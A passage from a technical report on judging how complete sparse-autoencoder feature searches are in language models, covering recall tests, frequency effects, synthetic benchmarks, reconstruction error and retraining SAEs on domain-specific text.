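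She could instead fix the level of detail in advance. Suppose two of four runs have a single base64 latent, a third has separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII, and the fourth has one for letters and one for everything else. If she counts these latents separately, she has five features, with three singletons and two doubletons, and Chao2 gives a total of 6.7. If she decides beforehand to count "base64 text" as one feature, every run has found it and nothing is missing. The right level depends on her purpose. The species data that Peng and colleagues used contained 12 phyla but 276 families large enough to test, and a search could find every phylum while missing most of the families.

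Counting subspaces makes more sense for continuous features. The circle with 24 latents then counts as one two-dimensional feature, however many arcs each run divides it into. Peng and colleagues found that the activations of twelve month-related latents reproduced the ring-like arrangement of all 366 dates. A researcher could count twelve features or one subspace, but would have no reason to count 366. Counting subspaces also helps when different seeds cover the same region with different latents, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, because the table then records one region that every run found instead of thousands of singletons.

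An auditor who counted only regions could report a complete search even though she had missed the narrow feature she was looking for.

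## Checking an estimate against features known to exist

An auditor can check a search without a statistical estimator if she already knows some of the concepts the model has learned. She lists them, looks for a latent for each, and calculates recall, the share she finds. If an SAE has latents for 90 of 100 medicines that the model knows about, the search is probably about 90% complete for medicines like those, but she can't conclude much about other concepts. For a stricter check, she can use synthetic activations, where she chooses every feature herself and so knows which ones the search should find.

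### The London boroughs

The earlier figure for the London boroughs comes from a recall test that Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024. Besides listing all the boroughs, Claude 3 Sonnet could name tens of streets in many of them, so it clearly knew about them. To find out whether an SAE had a latent for a particular concept, they used a three-step procedure:

1. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
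2. They took the five most active latents and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responded to.
3. A person read the five explanations and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to.

The standard was fairly strict. An explanation that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but one that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

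"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports finding latents for about 60% of London's boroughs in an SAE with 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive. It doesn't give the count, but London has 32 boroughs, so 19 of 32 would fit. The 95% binomial interval would then be about 42% to 75% (calculated here by Wilson's method). If the researchers checked every borough, there is no sampling uncertainty about the boroughs themselves, and the interval matters only to someone who treats them as a sample of similar concepts, such as districts of large cities.

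The procedure can also make mistakes. It misses a borough's latent if that latent is only the sixth most active, or if Sonnet explains it badly, and a generous reader may accept a latent that responds to something else. If the test detects a real latent with probability $s$ and wrongly reports one with probability $f$, the true recall $r$ follows from the observed share $o$:

$$r = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

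If $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, an observed rate of 60% would mean a true recall of about 65%. A researcher could estimate $f$ by running the procedure on invented boroughs, and $s$ by running it on concepts whose latents she has already identified by another method.

The choice of phrase may matter too. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave language models phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" and compared which latents were active on the noun. They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses.

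A recall test that uses one phrase per concept could therefore miss a latent that fires in a slightly different phrase. Trying several phrases would reduce this risk but increase the chance of a false match, so the invented boroughs should get the same number of phrases.

### How common a concept must be

Whether a concept has a latent depends strongly on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. They chose concepts with one-word names that had few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts were imperfect, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had latents, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

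In all three SAEs, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents. For the three widths, that is a little less than one mention per 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million tokens (calculated here from the shares of dead latents). The probability rises gradually, along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, and the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincide once each frequency is multiplied by the number of alive latents. A recall of 60% for the boroughs would be unsurprising if many of them have frequencies close to the 50% point.

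Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible connection with Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE with $N$ alive latents covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which matches what they observed. If frequencies instead fell as $1/n^2$, ten times as many latents would lower that frequency a hundredfold. The rule may therefore depend as much on the statistics of text as on how SAEs work.

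Zipf's law also shows how incomplete a dictionary could be while covering most of what happens in ordinary text. Suppose a model has a billion features that follow the law exactly, and the 12 million alive latents capture the 12 million most common. They would then hold only 1.2% of the features. Their share of all feature occurrences is a ratio of two sums:

$$\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{12{,}000{,}000} 1/n}{\sum_{n=1}^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} 1/n} \approx \frac{16.9}{21.3} \approx 79\%$$

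The table gives the same calculation for other totals.

| Features in the model | Share with a latent | Share of occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 12% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 1.2% | 79% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0012% | 60% |

Multiplying the total number of features by 10,000 lowers the covered share of occurrences by only about a third, so the missing mass is again a poor guide to the number of missing features. With a billion features, halving the missing mass would take about 110 million alive latents, or nine times as many (all figures calculated here).

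An SAE may lack a latent for a rare concept because it has too few latents or because it saw too few examples of the concept. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how quickly a dictionary learns each direction. Under ordinary gradient descent, if the latents' activations are held fixed, a feature that is active a thousandth as often moves its latent towards the right direction a thousandth as fast. In this analysis, Adam, an optimiser that many SAEs use, reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. Training for longer at the same width might therefore recover some missing features.

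### Concepts that are not a random sample

Using recall to estimate the total number of features tends to give too low a number. The method is a form of capture-recapture, with the list of boroughs as one of the two catches, and it has the same flaw: concepts that people think of are usually common ones, and SAEs find common ones most easily. With 12 million latents and 60% recall, the estimate is 20 million features. If the model had a billion, as in the Zipf example, that would be fifty times too low.

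Lists of concepts also leave out features that have no obvious name. Templeton and colleagues found latents that fire on a particular position in a list, whatever the item is. Few people would have thought to include these in a recall test, and we can't know how many similar features the SAEs missed.

A better test would choose concepts at random within frequency bands, such as one to ten mentions per million tokens, and report recall for each band. This would show at what frequency the search starts to fail, and a researcher could weight the bands by how often their concepts occur. The test would still cover only concepts that have names.

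A more basic objection is that a concept may not need its own latent, because several latents may specify it together, as in the earlier example of New York City. Training a classifier to recognise the concept from one latent, and then from perhaps five, can test this. If one latent works badly but five work well, the SAE has captured the information without giving it a dedicated latent. An auditor who only wants to detect mentions of a borough could then count it as found, but one who wants to read through a list of explanations could not, because none of the five explanations would name it.

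### Comparing recall with a baseline

Later recall tests have used other kinds of models. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on vectors from AlphaEarth, a model that represents places on the Earth's surface, using 159 known classes. A class counts as covered if at least one latent separates it from other places with an AUROC of 0.60 or more, where guessing scores 0.5. The SAEs, which had 1,024 latents with 16 active at a time, covered between 111 and 146 of the classes, depending on the type of SAE.

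The best SAE had a recall of 92%, but the coordinates of the original vectors covered 151 classes and principal components covered 153. At a threshold as low as 0.60, a coordinate that mixes several properties can be weakly related to many classes, so high recall by this standard is not evidence that the SAE has separated the features.

For this comparison, the paper applies the same counting rule to every representation and allows one coordinate to cover several classes. If each coordinate could cover only its best class, the original vectors could never cover more classes than they have coordinates, which would favour the much wider SAEs.

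*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares SAEs on image models with concept bottleneck models, which researchers train to use a list of human-chosen concepts. In one comparison, a standard SAE covered about 73% of the concepts. SAEs with random weights did not recover them meaningfully, so having many directions to choose from doesn't by itself explain the result. Coverage rose when more latents could be active at once, but concepts were also spread over more latents. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the sparsity setting.

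### Agreement between runs and true recovery

Researchers who generate activations from a known dictionary have a complete list of the features, which no one has for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that such synthetic data lets researchers measure how well a search recovers the true features. They can also use it to test whether agreement between runs, which is measurable on real models, is a good substitute for measuring recovery.

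Song and colleagues used TopK SAEs to compare how similar two runs are to each other with how similar a run is to the true features. Both scores are the average cosine similarity described earlier.

| True features | Latents | Agreement between runs | Recovery of true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | about 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

When the width was right, agreement matched recovery closely. SAEs with too many latents recovered the features well but agreed less, because several latents could match the same feature well and each run ended up with different ones. SAEs with too few latents did worse on both. Song and colleagues suggest using agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery, and it was no higher than recovery in these three cases. The bound would fail if the runs all learned the same wrong features, as may happen when the sparsity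 setting is too strict.

Neither score measures completeness. The average covers only as many pairs as the smaller dictionary allows, so in the last row it covers 80 true features and ignores the other 720. A perfect score of 1 would still leave 90% of the features missing. Completeness depends on the share of all true features that have a latent above some threshold:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true features with a distinct latent of cosine} \ge \theta}{\text{all true features}}$$

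Song and colleagues also made some features more common than others. They divided 800 features into ten groups whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents each group received was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.4. That formula implies about 38 latents for the most common group and one or two for the rarest, a ratio of 25 to 1, although the most common group appeared only ten times as often. Even the most common group had fewer latents than its 80 features.

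The same pattern appeared on Pythia-160M. Latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged a similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, while the most active ones averaged 0.96. This fits the synthetic result but doesn't prove that the rarer latents are worse matches for real features, since the model's real features are unknown.

### Synthetic data that resembles a language model

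Sixteen features in eight dimensions are a very easy test, and results on harder data can be much worse. Plascencia used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most about eight active at once. In the 200 main runs, only 215 of a possible 51,200 true features had a distinct latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, a recall of 0.4%. The best setting had an average recall of 3.6%. A dictionary of 256 random directions would give a typical best cosine of about 0.35 (calculated here), so the reported cosines of 0.5 to 0.7 are less impressive than they look.

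Doubling the training time at one setting barely changed the result. Another 3,300 runs covered all 165 planned settings with a faster training method. None of them produced a full recovery either, although a third had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded. The trained SAEs had 10 to 28 times the true density of active features, so they reconstructed the data by combining many latents that were only loosely related to the features.

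Plascencia used a standard ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty. In Song and colleagues' easiest test, that kind of SAE scored 0.63 for recovery, compared with 0.97 for TopK. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to, but they differ in too many ways to show whether TopK would succeed on Plascencia's data.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes several complications of real models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. Children of the same parent are never active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features tend to occur together, and some features are much more common than others.

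The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features cannot have their own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed occurrences, to measure how well each latent's firing matched its closest feature. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate fully.

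They also measured uniqueness, the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. This is more useful for counting features than average similarity because it reveals duplicate latents. But it requires no minimum similarity, so a latent that resembles no feature still counts as matching one.

A matching pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It gave the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery of the features got worse.

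Vafaii and colleagues gave SAEs one latent for each of the 16,384 features, so width did not limit how many they could learn. Their method, which compensates for rarity during learning, beat the standard SAEs they tested at recovering directions and at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. Standard training therefore misses some rare features that a different method can find in the same data.

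The benchmark has no extremely rare features. Each one is active in at least about one sample in 2,000, so the usual 200 million training samples contain the rarest about 100,000 times (calculated here). Every feature is therefore active in more than one sample in 4,096. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 4,096 alive latents would probably have a latent for each of the 16,384 features, which is impossible. The rule can't be applied to data with a different frequency distribution.

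Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe other limits. The benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction, which excludes the manifolds that real models may contain, and nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic. In an example from Bolik and colleagues, results on synthetic data did not transfer to real models. When two of the 70 synthetic features were active together, the active latents in sufficiently wide SAEs were roughly those for each feature alone, which is close to ideal. In real models, adding a single adjective could switch off a large share of a noun's latents.

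### Validating an estimator

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows why a plausible measure needs testing before anyone relies on it. Chanin checked several standard measures of SAE quality against true recovery on SynthSAEBench. One of them measures how well switching off latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. When many latents were switched off, its scores could correlate negatively with true recovery. On a real language model, scores on the same measure got worse during training at those settings.

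A test of a richness estimator could follow the same approach:

1. Plant a known number of features, including some that are rarer than the SAEs are likely to learn.
2. Train perhaps forty SAEs that differ only in random seed, and choose ten of them at random.
3. Build an incidence table by matching the ten runs' latents to one another, as with a real model, and calculate the estimates and their intervals.
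4. Build a second table by matching the latents to the planted features.
5. Compare the estimates with the truth, then repeat with other groups of ten and other planted dictionaries.

The second table separates matching errors from other errors. If the estimate is accurate with the second table but not with the first, the matching rule caused the error. If it is inaccurate with both, the cause is the estimator's assumptions or the SAEs. Repeating the test shows how often the 95% intervals contain the true value, although groups that share runs are not independent.

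The true number of features can mean either the number planted or the number that the recipe would find with many more runs. In an invented test with 4,000 planted features, 2,000 each have a 90% chance of appearing in any given run, 1,000 have a 20% chance and 1,000 have a 1% chance. The expected results, calculated for this report, are as follows.

| Quantity | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Found in ten runs | 2,988 |
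| Total estimated by Chao2 from ten runs | 3,178 |
| Found in twenty runs | 3,171 |
| Planted | 4,000 |

The estimate is more than 800 features below the planted total, but a researcher who checked it only by training ten more SAEs would think it almost perfect. With a real model she can do only that check, so passing it is weak evidence that the estimated total is right.

Two controls from Chanin's audit are also useful for testing an estimator. The first was a perfect SAE, built directly from the first 4,096 true directions. A researcher could similarly build several artificial runs from the true directions, including each feature with a chosen probability. Matching would then be trivial, so any remaining error would come from the statistics. The second control was SAEs with random weights. Nearly all their latents would be singletons, so an estimator would return many missing features,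 as with the randomised network. The researcher therefore has to check separately that the SAEs have learned something.

A researcher can also test the estimate by changing only the number of planted features. A useful estimate should rise if they double the number of moderately rare features, but hardly change if they add a million features that no run can learn. The frequency below which added features no longer affect the estimate is the limit of what it covers.

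An estimator that fails these tests is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there. As a compromise, a researcher could add a few hundred artificial directions to a real model's activations, at chosen frequencies and strengths, before training the SAEs. If ten runs together recovered 45 of 50 directions that appeared once per million tokens but only 5 of 50 that appeared once per hundred million, she would know roughly how rare a direction must be before this training recipe starts to miss it among the model's own features. But the artificial directions would not be related to one another as natural features are, so the SAEs could recover a larger or smaller share of them than of natural features with the same frequency.

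## Reading the unexplained part of the activations

Unlike tests against known or planted features, measuring reconstruction error does not require a list of features. Reconstruction error is the part of each activation that an SAE fails to rebuild. A feature with no latent should usually contribute to this error, but other things contribute too, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from missing features.

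### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, it is

$$1 - \frac{E\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{E\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

An SAE that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Papers use different formulas. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, divides by the squared length of $x$ without subtracting the average. If the average accounts for half of that squared length, an SAE that scores 0.9 by this formula scores 0.8 by the one above (calculated here).

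Researchers also replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements for SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3 models. Allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 barely changed the variance explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions. Parts of the activations that carry little variance can therefore affect those predictions.

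Some papers report this result as the loss recovered, where 0% is the model's loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is its normal loss. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that the scores tend to look good. For example, if the loss is normally 3.0, but 12 with the activations zeroed and 3.3 with the SAE, then the SAE has recovered 97% of the loss, but the model typically gives the correct next token 26% less probability than it normally does (calculated here).

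Even very wide SAEs leave a lot out. The three that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that when earlier researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

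A high score can also hide a large error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that in many models a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction. Their SAEs rebuilt that direction almost perfectly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs with 14,336 latents explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then approximately

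$$\text{unexplained share elsewhere} = \frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1-w}$$

The correction matters for some recent public SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs with up to a million latents for the Gemma 3 models. For these, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share, so an overall score of 90% would correspond to about 79% outside that direction. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), whose SAEs have up to 128,000 latents, the ratio was about 99. The Qwen researchers had removed extreme activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations from the test text as well, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

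The dominant direction also creates false singletons. Each TopK run reconstructs it from a different set of 38 to 106 latents, almost none of which recur in other runs. GPT-2 dictionaries use about 65 such latents per run, so by this report's calculation, ten runs would add roughly 650 singletons for a direction that every run reconstructed. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely solves this. But the share of all latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement between runs has other causes.

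### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a linear formula could predict an SAE's error from the original activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted the formulas on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. They report that the formulas predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Across SAEs, the figures ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its size.

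This suggests that features are missing. Suppose an SAE has no latent for French text, and the direction for French is perpendicular to everything it has learned. The error then contains the activation's component along that direction, which a linear formula can calculate. It is harder to predict errors that arise when the SAE activates the wrong latents, because the choice of latents is not a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

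$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

The sum covers features that have no latent, where $y_i$ is a feature's direction and $w_i$ is its strength. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't made of sparse features, and the introduced part is error that the SAE adds, for example by getting a latent's strength wrong. They suggest that the linearly predictable error is mostly missing features and the dense part, while the rest, which they call nonlinear error, is mostly introduced by the SAE.

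Shrinkage could also make error predictable. An SAE that returned every activation at 90% of its strength would have a perfectly predictable error and no missing features. The predicted error would then point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The first SAE's latents were also about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences fit the theory, but they are small, and nonlinear error may well contain some missing features too.

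The method worked on simulated data in which one SAE's latents served as the true features. Its estimates of the dense and introduced parts closely tracked the amounts of noise the researchers had added. When 100,000 random directions served as the true features instead, the method failed even without noise. How well it separates the parts in a real model therefore depends on how that model's features are arranged, which nobody knows.

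Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Ranking passages by linear error instead of total error is therefore probably a better way to find ones that contain missing features.

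### Error that more latents would remove

Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents per token, to find out how much of the error would disappear with greater width. The nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share $N$ of the variance. They fitted the total unexplained share with a power law plus a floor $B$, the form that Gao and colleagues had used for reconstruction loss. $B$ was higher than $N$, so the error has three parts. As an invented example, suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, $B$ is 20% and $N$ is 12%. Ten percentage points would disappear with enough latents, and Engels and colleagues attribute this part to absent features. Another eight points are linear error that remains at any width, and the other 12 are nonlinear error.

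As width grows without limit, the total error falls toward $B$ rather than zero. If the fit is right, an SAE could have a latent for every feature that more width can reveal and still leave a substantial error. Researchers therefore can't rely on zero error to tell them when the search is finished.

The floor is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve beyond the widths tested. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. The floor also depends on the sparsity setting, since the nonlinear error fell when more latents could be active.

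Error can also fall without any new latents. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed but chose which latents to activate with a slower, more careful method, which reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%. In a more extreme case, Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations in three models, an SAE limited to 64 active latents used about 63 of them at least partly on the dominant direction. The dictionary may have had latents for the other features in those tokens, but the limit left almost no room for them to fire.

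### Why error does not convert into a count

Suppose a missing feature is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens with strength $a_i$, and its direction is perpendicular to the others active at the time. It adds $p_i a_i^2$ to the average squared error. The error from missing features is therefore

$$\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} p_i\, a_i^2$$

The unexplained part of the activations is like the missing mass, except that it weights each occurrence of a missing feature by its squared strength. Neither is much use for estimating how many features are missing.

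For example, suppose every token has 20 active features, each contributing 5 units of squared length, for a total of 100. The searches in this example have the same error.

| Search | Features missed | Frequency of each | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 token in 10 | 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 |
| B | 10,000 | 1 token in 10,000 | 10,000 × 0.0001 × 5 = 5 |
| C | None, but every latent fires 22.4% too weakly | | 0.224² × 100 = 5 |

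Searches A and B both miss an average of one feature per token, so even the loss in model performance might not distinguish them. A single dense component with an average squared length of 5 would produce the same error.

Search C is an example of shrinkage, which the sparsity penalty causes. If one latent with a unit-length direction should have strength $a$, the loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent fires too weakly. To detect this, O'Neill and colleagues calculate the relative reconstruction bias:

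$$\gamma = \frac{E\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{E[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

A value below 1 indicates shrinkage. It would be about 0.78 in search C. It was close to 1 for both their own SAEs and the Gemma Scope SAEs, which do not penalise strength.

Comparing lengths alone would be misleading. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a statistics page for one Gemma Scope SAE, lists reconstructions 0.92 times as long as the activations but a bias of 1.00. By this report's calculation, an SAE that perfectly rebuilt 85% of the squared length and left out the rest would have the same two values.

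Even with strong assumptions, small uncertainties about the error greatly change the estimated count. Suppose that, in the earlier Zipf's law example, all features are equally strong and the SAE, which captures the 12 million most common ones, leaves 35% of the squared length unexplained. If missing features caused all of that error, the model would have about 100 billion features, but if a third of it had other causes, the total would be about 2 billion (both figures calculated here).

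A low reconstruction error doesn't mean the search found every feature either, since SAEs can reconstruct synthetic data almost perfectly without recovering its features. The error is more useful for testing one latent at a time, as in the stitching experiments.

### Retraining on one subject

If an SAE lacks latents for rare features, training it on text where those features are more common should help. Suppose the name of a disease appears once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 50,000 tokens of medical text. By the frequency rule found for Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE trained on general text would need about 10 million alive latents for a 50% chance of having one for the disease, while an SAE trained on medical text would need about 50,000.

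O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 activations from about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. The SAEs had between 16,384 and about a million latents. They explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs and did less damage to the model's predictions. A linear formula also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, which suggests that they had learned some of what the general SAEs missed.

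Some of the improvement may come from overfitting, because the paper describes no separate test set for these measurements. O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher nonlinear share than for Gemma Scope, which by their formula means more nonlinear error relative to the activation. This is puzzling because they describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear.

The examples O'Neill and colleagues give suggest that the medical SAEs learned more specific features. They list latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear, whereas their examples from a Gemma Scope SAE include latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". They selected these examples, and they don't count the medical features each SAE found. They still conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Low linear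 error can't support that conclusion, because an SAE might miss thousands of rare medical features with almost no increase in that error.

A researcher can do the missing count by training an SAE on medical text and looking for latents with no match in the general SAE. She also needs a control, because many latents go unmatched even between runs on the same text. If 9,000 medical latents have no match, but neither do 7,000 latents from a second general run of the same size, only about 2,000 can be attributed to the change of text. She should then check that these latents recur in other medical runs and reduce the error on held-out medical text. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues have released some of the control runs, with extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at several layers.

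Continuing to train the general SAE on the new text may take less compute than training one from scratch. McDougall and colleagues did this with conversations for the chat versions of Gemma 3. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the ones that changed are easy to identify. But runs that start from the same SAE are not independent, so an estimate of how many medical features remain should use runs trained from scratch.

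For an auditor, the right domain is text that shows the behaviour she is worried about. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. This won't help with a behaviour she has never seen and can't prompt the model to produce, because she would have no text to train on.
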